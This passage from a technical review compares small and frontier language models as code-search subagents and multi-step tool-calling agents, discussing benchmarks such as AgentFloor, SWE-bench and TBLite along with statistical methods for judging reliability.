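| GPT-5.4 | FastContext | 72.3 | 35.9 |

Training helped CodeScout a great deal, and CodeScout-4B beat a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that had not had this training, which scored 62.9 for files and 24.0 for functions. But the best CodeScout model was 13 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files and 21 points behind on functions. The paper's claim that CodeScout sometimes beats closed models is based on comparisons with older or weaker ones, such as GPT-5-Chat in a different harness.

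The reminder in the table was a message before the last turn telling the model to submit its answer. Without it, Claude's file score was 0.8 and GPT-5's was 3.2, because both models kept searching until they ran out of turns. A turn limit could also have put frontier models at a disadvantage in Cognition's in-house test. Pan and colleagues report that SWE-grep matched or beat them in about a tenth of the time, with every model limited to four turns, but only SWE-grep had trained under that limit. Some of the speed also came from hardware. SWE-grep ran on Cerebras chips at 650 tokens per second, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

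In FastContext's harness, the trained 4-billion-parameter model was about level with GPT-5.4. That is a good result for such a small model, but GPT-5.4's scores there are well below those of the older GPT-5 in CodeScout's harness. One likely reason is that FastContext returns line ranges and the scorer counts every function a range touches, so an overly wide range lowers precision. The small model may therefore have matched GPT-5.4 in an answer format that doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 can search.

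Switching to FastContext's harness raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's function score from 13.3 to 37.8, a slightly larger gain than CodeScout's training produced. In that harness, training added less than a point. It raised recall from 47% to 68% but lowered precision from 37% to 33%, so the trained model found more of the right functions and returned more wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues compared CodeGrep with BM25 and an embedding model from the company Jina, scoring all three on their own test set. They didn't compare it with any large search agent.

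| Retriever | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.5% | 38.6% | 0.359 |
| Jina embeddings, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.5% | 46.8% | 0.427 |
| CodeGrep, 14 billion parameters | 67.7% | 43.5% | 0.576 |

CodeGrep was much more precise than the embedding model but found slightly fewer of the relevant files. The results show that it retrieves better than two methods that take little compute, but they don't show whether it can replace a large model.

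### Does the lead model solve more problems?

Better searching has led to only modest gains on the main task. The table gives the share of bugs each lead model fixed with and without a trained search model.

| Search model | Lead model | Test | Alone | With search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScout-14B | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| CodeScout-14B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 45.2% | 46.0% |
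| CodeGrep | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| FastContext-4B | GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro, 200 tasks | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| FastContext-4B | GLM-5.1 | SWE-bench Pro, 200 tasks | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| FastContext-4B | Kimi-K2.6 | SWE-bench Pro, 200 tasks | 31.0% | 33.5% |

Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks. CodeGrep's gain of 1.2 percentage points is six tasks out of 500. It could be partly luck, since Chen and colleagues cite a standard deviation of 0.7 points for their lead model's score without retrieval. But all three versions of CodeGrep raised the score, which makes a small real effect more plausible.

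Sutawika and colleagues also gave the lead model the true locations from the human fix, to measure how much a perfect search model would help. The 30-billion-parameter lead model then fixed 52.0% of the bugs, compared with 46.0% with CodeScout and 45.2% alone, so CodeScout achieved about an eighth of the possible gain. With the 4-billion-parameter lead model, CodeScout achieved more than half of the possible gain, since perfect locations raised the score only to 19.6%. But the search model in that experiment was more than three times the size of the lead model, so the lead model was not delegating to a smaller one.

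Even when given the correct locations, the larger model failed to fix nearly half the bugs. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that most of their lead model's failures came from writing the fix rather than finding the right file. If so, better search models alone can't raise success rates much.

FastContext's abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.5 points. That gain came from GPT-5.4 using a second copy of itself to search in a separate context, which raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 46.0% to 51.5%. When a trained small model did the search, the largest gain was 5 points, for GLM-5.1.

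Still, the small models usually did better than a second copy of the lead model. Zhang and colleagues tested three lead models on two bug-fixing benchmarks and a set of questions about code. FastContext-4B raised the score in all nine combinations of lead model and test, and beat the second copy in seven. Most of the individual differences are too small to mean much, but their consistency is fairly good evidence that the trained model helps. The lead models were all strong, and the researchers used only one simple harness, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for other agents.

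According to SWE-grep's announcement, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lead model solved the same number of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks with SWE-grep as without it, but finished sooner with it.

### What does it save?

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest accounting, because they include the search model's own tokens. GPT-5.4 cost $282.47 to run alone on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, and $208.92 when FastContext-4B searched for it. The small model used 22.58 million tokens over 162 searches, about 139,000 per search, which would cost $4.52 at a commercial rate for models of its size. With that cost included, the saving was 24%.

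Token savings were larger for questions about code, which require no editing. GPT-5.4 used about 50% fewer tokens with either the 4-billion- or the 30-billion-parameter search model. The 60% saving in the paper's abstract again comes from using a second copy of GPT-5.4 as the search model, and it excludes the tokens that copy used.

According to the published results, CodeGrep cut the agent's average token use per solved bug by 19%, from 631,000 to 514,000. The two averages cover slightly different sets of bugs, because the agent solved some only with CodeGrep and others only without it. On the 96 bugs it solved both ways, the saving was 15%.

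A bug in the web framework Django shows where such savings can come from. A certain kind of database field caused a crash on the SQLite database. Without CodeGrep, the lead model searched the code for "oauth2", a word that appeared in the bug report but had nothing to do with Django's code. It took 74 actions, used 3.2 million tokens and never produced a fix. With CodeGrep, it received a list of three files that included the right one. The lead model still had to find the relevant lines, but it fixed the bug in 15 actions with 307,000 tokens.

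A FastContext search can also increase the number of commands and tokens the main model uses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, on the website generator Hugo, FastContext returned a broad list with many irrelevant files ahead of the useful ones. GPT-5.4 then searched the code base again. Its search and read commands rose from 83 to 170, and its tokens from 2.0 million to 3.6 million, although it did fix the bug.

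### Is a wrong file worse than a missing one?

The Hugo case fits Cognition's view that precision matters more than recall, and CodeGrep's experiments also support it. When Chen and colleagues gave the lead model two files from BM25 for each bug, it fixed 25.2% of the bugs, compared with 25.8% without retrieval. On the 94 bugs it fixed both ways, it used 38.6% more tokens with BM25. The Jina embedding model made little difference to the success rate and saved some tokens.

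Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps only above a precision threshold, somewhere between 45% and 68%. The idea is plausible, but three retrievers are too few to show whether there is a threshold or the benefit rises steadily with precision. The retrievers also differ in other ways, such as how many files they return.

FastContext returned many irrelevant functions and still saved tokens, possibly because its lead model had more control over what it read. CodeGrep's results go straight into the lead model's prompt, whereas GPT-5.4 could choose whether to call FastContext and was instructed to read only the one or two most relevant locations. A search model probably needs to be more precise when the lead model has to read more of its output.

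### Why small models guess instead of searching

A model that answers questions from documents can also answer from memory, which a code searcher usually can't do. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small models search less than large ones despite knowing less. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.72 times per question and Qwen3-32B searched 3.02 times.

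When asked where the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born, the large model searched for the director (Sergio Corbucci) and then for his birthplace (Italy). The small model planned to search but didn't. It wrongly recalled that the director was Sergio Leone, doubted this, and then guessed that the name Corbucci was Spanish. In other cases, the small model wrote its search request in the wrong format, so the harness didn't run it.

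The usual remedy is to fine-tune the small model on successful searches by a large one. Liu and colleagues did this with examples from Qwen3-32B, but the small model's searches rose only to 1.89 per question. The large model often relied on its own knowledge, and the small model learned to do the same without having that knowledge. In 66 questions that the large model had answered correctly and the small one had not, the researchers found invented or misused knowledge in 33 and insufficient or poor retrieval in 23, with some overlap.

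The researchers then tried what they call an Always-Search Policy. They used a new prompt to instruct the teacher to behave as if it knew nothing and to look up every fact. They also discarded any example in which the teacher used a phrase such as "I remember" instead of searching. The table compares the models by F1, which here measures how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct ones.

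| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Frames | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, always-search | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.84 | 58.2 | 71.5 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 3.02 | 60.3 | 73.1 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

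The new training nearly closed the gap with the large model on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, whose questions involve fairly simple chains of facts. The training questions came only from HotpotQA, so the gain on Bamboogle is a good sign that the habit of searching transfers. But the small model remained well behind on Frames and scored only about half as high as the large model on BrowseComp-Plus, where always searching was no better than ordinary distillation. Harder questions seem to require skill at deciding what to search for, not just a habit of searching.

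The small model also had help from Qwen3-32B, which read the retrieved documents in every run and passed on a summary of one to three sentences. The experiment therefore shows that a 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn to direct a search, but not that it can read the documents by itself. A developer who copied this set-up would still need to run the large model after each search. The whole process took about 3.1 seconds per question on HotpotQA, compared with 10.3 seconds when the large model also directed the search.

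Liu and colleagues tested whether models could search less by answering their most confident queries from memory. When the large model did this for 10% of queries, its score fell by 0.6 points. The small model did much worse when it skipped even a few searches, losing 4.8 points at 5% of queries and 15 points at 10%.

A model that always searches depends on what it finds. In the prompt behind the training examples, the researchers even wrote that search results could be trusted without further doubt. When they replaced a tenth of the results with failed searches, the trained models lost about 2 points and the untrained model about 12, so the trained models could recover when a search found nothing. Misleading results lowered scores more, by nearly 5 points for the trained models and 15 for the untrained model.

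### Programs instead of single searches

Another approach gives the small model more control over the retriever. In *Learning to Program Retrievals*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs. A program can run BM25 and embedding search together, merge the results, rerank them and print only the best few. The other documents never enter the model's context, so a broad search doesn't give the model more tokens to read.

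Good programs are hard to discover by trial and error. During reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues took programs that had done badly and changed one part, such as the retriever or the number of results. They ran the new versions and fine-tuned the model on those that found enough evidence.

The 4-billion-parameter model answered an average of 51.5% of questions exactly right across seven benchmarks. The best 8-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method averaged 49.4%. With embedding search as its only tool, the smaller model averaged 47.3%, so most of its advantage came from the extra tools and the altered programs. Questions that required combining many documents remained very hard, and even the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on them was 19%. The comparison included no frontier model.

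### Company results

Two companies reported in 2026 that their specialised search models matched or beat frontier models. Both sell the technology they tested, and in both cases the search model came with a better search engine.

Mixedbread's *Introducing Toast 1* (2026) describes a search agent that can work alone or as a subagent. On OfficeQA Pro V2, a set of 90 questions about complex financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 33% correctly in OpenAI's Codex harness. With Toast 1 as a subagent, it answered 70% correctly, at about $1.15 per question. The best earlier result was 60%, by Claude Fable 5 in a different harness, at about $4 per question. Databricks, which made the benchmark, ran the earlier tests and Mixedbread ran its own, so the settings may have differed.

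A smaller experiment separates the effect of Toast 1 from that of Mixedbread's search engine. On 33 legal research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used 80.6 million tokens with ordinary file search, 47.0 million with the search engine, and 23.0 million with both the search engine and Toast 1. The search engine accounted for more than half of the reduction. Neither changed the task score, which was 55 in all three cases.

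Applied Compute's *Training a Specialist Code Search Agent with turbopuffer* (2026) reports on a model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Applied Compute trained it with GRPO for turbopuffer, a company that sells a search database. The model learned to answer a detailed question about a single code base hidden among up to 1,000, and to find every code base, among up to 100, that used a particular programming pattern.

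The model had ordinary file tools and a prepared index. To search the index, it wrote code like the answer it expected, and the search engine looked for similar code. This helps because code resembles other code more than it resembles a question in English. After training, the model almost stopped using grep and needed about half as many calls on the first task.

Applied Compute's model beat every frontier model tested on the first task but not on the second, which required finding an abstract pattern rather than specific text. Applied Compute designed both tasks and trained its model on them, while the frontier models were not trained on them. GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct. The result is best read as evidence that training works for a company with one well-defined kind of search.

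Applied Compute says the model makes a search up to 100 times cheaper. That figure covers only the model's tokens, not the cost of building and updating the index. The index is worth that cost when a collection is large, changes slowly and gets many searches. When the number of codebases grew from 20 to 300, searches with grep took 11 times as long, while searches with the index took 1.2 times as long.

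## On which tasks is a small model as reliable, and how much testing shows it?

Small models do about as well as a large one on tasks that need a single tool call, but the evidence that they match it gets weaker with each additional step. Much of the evidence comes from AgentFloor, a benchmark on which Karmakar and Chatterjee compared 16 downloadable models with GPT-5 in May 2026. Nearly all of the 16 were general models. Readers can easily misread the results if they don't know how errors compound over several steps and how many trials a claim needs.

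### How errors compound

If one mistake ruins a task and the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. That is 67% for 20 steps at 98% per step (0.98²⁰). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

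A model that is 98% accurate on each step completes a 34-step task about half the time. At 99% accuracy, the task length for the same success rate is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Two models with almost the same accuracy on single calls can therefore differ greatly on long tasks.

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models of different sizes can repeat a simple step without error, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models, with about 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first.

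The steps were not independent, because models made more mistakes after earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for larger models. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. The formula therefore overestimates how often a model that builds on its own errors will succeed, and underestimates this for an agent that notices and corrects them.

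Longer tasks are harder for strong models too. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 82.3 on one-turn scenarios to 51.2 on seven-turn ones. The score fell less, from 78.2 to 62.3, when the number of available tools rose from one to seven.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same request. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while it changes orders or bookings. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one.

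Programmers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, because they can run tests and keep the attempt that works. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues measured the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With four successes in five trials, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%, while pass@3 is 100%.

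Pass^8 is the chance that a model succeeds on all of eight attempts at a task. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of only 43% (0.9⁸). GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and bad at others, which is useful to a developer who can tell them apart. Yao and colleagues left out models with 7 or 13 billion parameters because the benchmark was too hard for them.

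Newer models still solve some tasks on one attempt and fail them on another. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in real products, GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 57.6% all three times.

Small models may be more consistent than large ones, but a model can be consistent by failing every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 hosted models five times on each task and found that the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, so a model that always fails gets a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The smaller models were cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini, whose sizes are not public.

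### How many clean trials are enough?

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred such trials support a rate below 3%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,740 trials in total to support a rate below 0.1%.

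In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. Kaur adds that the trials must be roughly independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Running 30 tasks a hundred times each gives 3,000 results but shows little about how the model would do on a new task.

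### Comparing two models

McNemar's test compares two models on the same cases, using only those where one succeeds and the other fails, because only those show which model does better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements that all favour one model give a *p*-value of 0.0625 (2 × 0.5⁵), just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and six give 0.031.

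*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases. Both methods are right on seven, both are wrong on four, only the new method is right on eight, and only the old one is right on one. The significance test uses only the nine cases where the methods differ. If each of those were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur 3.9% of the time.

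A one-sided test checks only whether one particular model is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses one to detect models that have deteriorated. The one-sided *p*-value is half the two-sided one when the disagreements go the expected way, so five disagreements, all in that direction, give 0.031. But researchers have to choose the direction before they see the results.

A small enough test will miss almost any difference between two models, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends an equivalence test. The researcher first declares a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same", and then runs two one-sided tests to rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval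 for the difference lies within the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new model is worse by more than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number.

Two sets of scores can differ significantly and still count as equivalent if the difference is within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. Four models' scores differed significantly under McNemar's test, but the largest difference was 4.8 points, so all four passed the equivalence test.

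### The AgentFloor test

AgentFloor has 30 tasks, five in each of six tiers of increasing difficulty. The model has eight tools for jobs such as searching records, checking a constraint and submitting a decision. The tools use a small invented database that never changes, so failures or changes in a web service can't affect the results. A run passes only if the model gives the right answer, makes the required calls and does nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool or repeating an identical call.

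Each of the 16 open models attempted every task in five wordings, five times per wording. With five tasks in each tier, that is 125 runs per model per tier. GPT-5 attempted three wordings of each task, three times per wording, for 45 runs per tier. Including extra experiments, there were 16,542 runs. Before analysing the results, Karmakar and Chatterjee chose a margin of 10 percentage points and picked Gemma 4 26B, the open model with the highest overall score, for the main comparison with GPT-5.

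The table gives pass rates. The Gemma and GPT-5 columns cover the runs the two models had in common (49 in the last tier), and the last column covers all 125.

| Tier | What the task requires | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Best model up to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 92% |
| A | One tool call | 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 96% |
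| B | Passing one tool's result to another | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% | 84% |
| C | Choosing the next step from a result | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% | 56% |
| D | Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% | 36% |
| E | Long planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 16% |
| Overall | | | 60.0% | 59.6% | 55% |

Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 are almost tied overall. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +5.1 points, which is within the margin. Gemma runs on one machine, but it is above the usual 10-billion-parameter cutoff for small models. The best small model overall was Ministral 3 8B, at 55%. The last column slightly overstates how well small models do, because the best of ten is chosen separately for each tier.

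Scores drop most between two-step chains (tier B) and branching (tier C). The 16 open models' average score fell from 57% to 23%, and Qwen3 14B went from 84% to 16%. GPT-5 also fell, from 82% to 51%, so branching is hard for large models too. The compounding of errors over more calls explains only part of the decline across the tiers. Gemma passed 96% of the single-call tasks over all its runs. If each call succeeded independently at that rate, it would pass 92% of the two-step chains, but it passed only 72%.

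Two models with the same overall score can also fail in different ways. On the long planning tasks, Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and invented tools in 36%. GPT-5 never invented a tool, but it usually stopped early, after at least two successful calls in 39% of runs and after one call or none in 24%.

These differences affect which remedies work. Adding an instruction to submit its decision raised Ministral 3 8B from zero to five passes out of five on one long planning task, because the model had been doing the work but writing its answer as ordinary text. The same instruction had no effect on the four other models tested with it. Telling models to plan, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models tested. Ministral lost 33 points, often because it wrote a careful plan and then never called a tool.

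### How strong is the tie with GPT-5?

GPT-5's weak result on the tier without tools came from a single task, which was to summarise an incident and mention certain points. GPT-5 failed it all nine times because it paraphrased the source in technical terms that the scorer's keyword matching missed. Karmakar and Chatterjee consider the result fair because smaller models passed under the same rules. But keyword matching rewards copying the source's words, which doesn't make a summary better.

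Without that tier, Gemma averages about 53% on the remaining five and GPT-5 about 57%. If the nine failures counted as passes, GPT-5's overall score would rise to 63.0%, against 60.0% for Gemma. GPT-5 leads by about three points either way. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the two models would still pass the 10-point equivalence test without the tier, but the near-exact tie is partly an artefact of one task.

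A 10-point margin is also wide for routine work. With it, a model that fails 12% of the time would count as equivalent to one that fails 2% of the time, despite making six times as many mistakes.

The evidence for individual tiers is weaker still. Gemma passed the equivalence test on single calls, but on tiers B, C and D the intervals were too wide to show whether either model was better, as Karmakar and Chatterjee acknowledge. The widths imply that the models disagreed on roughly 30% of the paired runs. AgentFloor has 45 pairs per tier, but at that rate of disagreement, two equally good models would need about 260 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing a 10-point equivalence test, and about 6,400 for a 2-point test.

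On the long planning tasks, GPT-5 passed five of its 49 runs and Gemma passed none, so neither model is usable for them. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that GPT-5 is strictly better because their interval for the difference excludes zero. But McNemar's test, which uses only the five runs where the models disagree, gives p = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The number of runs also overstates the evidence. Each tier has 25 distinct prompts, and the models ran each prompt five times with randomness turned off. Of the open models' 96 tier scores, 85 are multiples of 4%, as expected if the five repeats of a prompt nearly always gave the same result. If so, each score in effect comes from 25 trials instead of 125.

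This weakens the paper's advice on the smallest model a developer can trust. For a target of 80%, the paper recommends a 3-billion-parameter model for single calls, because that model's score of 88% has a 95% interval of 82% to 94%. With 25 trials, the interval would be about 69% to 97%, so the model's true success rate might well be below 80%. Even a perfect score on 25 prompts would only be evidence that the failure rate is below about 12%. Each tier also has just five tasks, so scores on another five might be quite different.

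Larger paired tests are feasible for simpler tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compared specialised models of under a billion parameters with GPT-5.4 and Claude on relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people or things named in a text are related. The specialised models did clearly better on the same tens of thousands of examples. However, the large models had no examples in their prompts. Each small model was also trained only once, so the study doesn't show how much another training run would change the result. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* evaluates small models separately at each point where a working home-automation system calls a model.

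### What a passed task costs

AgentFloor also reports cost per passed task, which is the cost of a run divided by the pass rate. These are some of the results for models running on a Mac, at an assumed $0.50 per hour, and for GPT-5 at its list price.

| Model | Overall pass rate | Cost per passed task | Time per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 3B | 40% | $0.00046 | 3.3 seconds |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55% | $0.00098 | 7.1 seconds |
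| Gemma 4 26B | 60% | $0.0022 | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 60% | $0.033 | 41 seconds |

Gemma was about 15 times cheaper than GPT-5 on the Mac, but only three times cheaper on a rented GPU at $2.50 per hour. The Mac figure includes only the cost of time spent on the tasks, so a computer that is idle for most of the day would cost more per task. Granite's cost was low, but its pass rate was 40%, and most of its passes were on the easiest tiers.

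The 15-fold saving is out of date because hosted models are now much cheaper than GPT-5 was in this test. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna starts at $0.10 and $0.50. If Luna used as many tokens and passed as many tasks as GPT-5, each passed task would cost between $0.0016 and $0.0026 at those prices, about the same as Gemma on the Mac. This is only an estimate, because nobody seems to have published an AgentFloor score for Luna.

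### Why a function-calling model came last

FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model built for function calling, had the lowest score in AgentFloor, passing none of its runs in any tier. A general model with 600 million parameters passed 44% of the single-call tasks.

FunctionGemma may still be useful after fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* page describes the model as a base for further training, and AgentFloor tested it without any. According to VentureBeat, fine-tuning raised accuracy on Google's own test of phone commands from 58% to 85%. That is a rise of 27 percentage points, which Google reports as a 47% improvement relative to the starting score. Ji (2026), in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, explains how to train the model to choose between tools with similar purposes, and says specific applications often need specialist models.

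AgentFloor's strict call-format rules could also partly explain the zero. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a format mismatch affected another model, Mistral Small 3.2, which passed 93% of single-call tasks but only 16% of two-step chains. But FunctionGemma also failed every task that needed no tools, so call format can't explain all of its failures. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained for function calling will work with new tools straight away.

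### Newer tests on longer tasks

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, and no newer AgentFloor run appears to be available. The closest recent comparison is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026), which tested models on many-step command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code base. The large model was GLM-5.2, one of the strongest downloadable models. The small ones were Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training for command-line work.

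The table covers TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. For the third row, each model read the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and picked the one it judged most likely to have succeeded.

| Measure on TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Picked a successful attempt | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
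| Overestimate of own success rate | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |

The small models could solve most of these tasks given enough attempts, but not reliably on the first. Specialised training raised the first-attempt score by 13 points but did not raise the score over 32 attempts, so it mainly made the model more reliable on tasks that the general model could already solve sometimes. The gap was much larger on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Tmax-9B scored 31.5% on one attempt and GLM-5.2 scored 62.3%.

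Retrying helps only if something, such as a set of tests for code, can identify the successful attempt. The small models were bad at identifying it. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. On TBLite, picking attempts at random would have scored 42.0%. Using the model's own judgement added 12 points, while perfect selection would have added 43. However, the models judged only from the written record and might do better if they could run their own tests.

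Overconfidence in a small model also makes it harder to route difficult requests to a larger one. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88% before starting, then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and succeeded 26 times. A developer who sent requests to the large model only when the small model's estimate was low would have kept this task on the small model.

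A model that runs on one machine did better in a programming benchmark by the web-framework project Ruby on Rails (2026). Qwen 3.8-27B scored 48 out of 63 in August, which placed it in the middle of the models tested. Ruby on Rails gave every model the same harness and ran each task three times. Qwen took a median of 27 minutes per run, 1.7 times as long as the next-slowest model.

### Does a more elaborate agent help a small model?

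Changing the system around a small model can also make it more useful. In *Rethinking Scale*, a paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 general models of up to about 10 billion parameters on 20 sets of financial data, with tasks including answering questions, summarising reports and predicting bankruptcies. Each model was tested answering directly, as a single agent with a calculator and search tools, and as a team in which a supervisor passed each request to one of three specialists. The agents had at most five turns.

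| Measure | Direct answer | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 99.67% | 79.92% | 72.01% |
| Relative quality gain | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Time per request | 12.4 seconds | 23.3 seconds | 22.8 seconds |
| Tokens per request | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |

A request counts as completed here if it returned a valid response, right or wrong. The single agent failed to complete a fifth of requests, often because its record outgrew the context window or because it didn't hand over work when it should have. In the team, handovers often failed or never started. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. Gemma 3 270M, the general model Google built FunctionGemma from, couldn't run as an agent on most tasks.

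Wang and Brorsson conclude that a single agent gives the best balance of quality and cost, but their quality figure is hard to interpret because it averages relative gains. A rise from 1% to 30% counts as a gain of 29, while a rise from 60% to 90% counts as 0.5, so a few very low starting scores can dominate the average. Direct answers remained competitive on simpler tasks such as classifying text and picking out names.

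The team used more energy per request than direct answers did. The paper reports that it used 71% less energy per token, but it also used six times as many tokens. Multiplying average energy per token by average tokens per request gives about 4.3 joules per request for direct answers, 8.2 for the single agent and 7.6 for the team. Per completed request, the figures are about 4.3, 10.3 and 10.6 joules, respectively.

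The study included no large model, so it can't show whether tools make a small model perform as well as a large one. It shows that adding tools can improve a small model's answers while making it fail more often. Wang and Brorsson recommend falling back to the direct answer when the agent gets stuck, which would ensure a response, though it might be wrong.

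## What happened when a working system was tested one kind of call at a time?

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, published by Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues in October 2026, tested nine models in Wactorz, an open-source framework for controlling a building's devices in ordinary language. The models were tested at five call sites, the points where the system calls a model, on 280 cases from two real installations, a household and an office. The best local models did about as well as hosted ones at most call sites, but they had 12 and 26 billion parameters, above the usual cutoff for a small model. Models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer kept up only when they had to pick a label from a list. Several also failed at device control in ways their average scores didn't show.

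All nine were general models with no extra training for these jobs. Seven ran on one desktop machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 4 bits per parameter. These seven were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters and Google's Gemma4 E2B, E4B, 12B and 26B. The "E" stands for "effective", so E2B uses roughly 2 billion parameters at a time. The 26B model is a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were hosted.

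### The five call sites

Wactorz controls devices through Home Assistant, a widely used program for smart homes. The five call sites ask for very different things:

1. **Intent routing** (36 cases). The model labels each message as immediate device control, Home Assistant management, a standing rule such as "if the door opens, message me", or anything else. The scorer compares the label with the correct one.
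2. **Home Assistant action** (28 cases). For management requests, the model picks one of ten labels, such as "list devices" or "edit automation".
3. **Actuation** (116 cases). The model receives a request and a list of every device in the building, and writes the calls that would carry the request out. If the building has no such device, the correct answer is an empty list.
4. **Planning** (50 cases). The model designs a standing rule as a set of small programs, with real device identifiers, schedules and the message channels that connect them. In five cases the building can't support the rule, and the model should decline.
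5. **Code generation** (50 cases). The model writes the Python for one of those programs. The cases are grouped by how the code has to use the framework's own functions, for example to subscribe to a channel.

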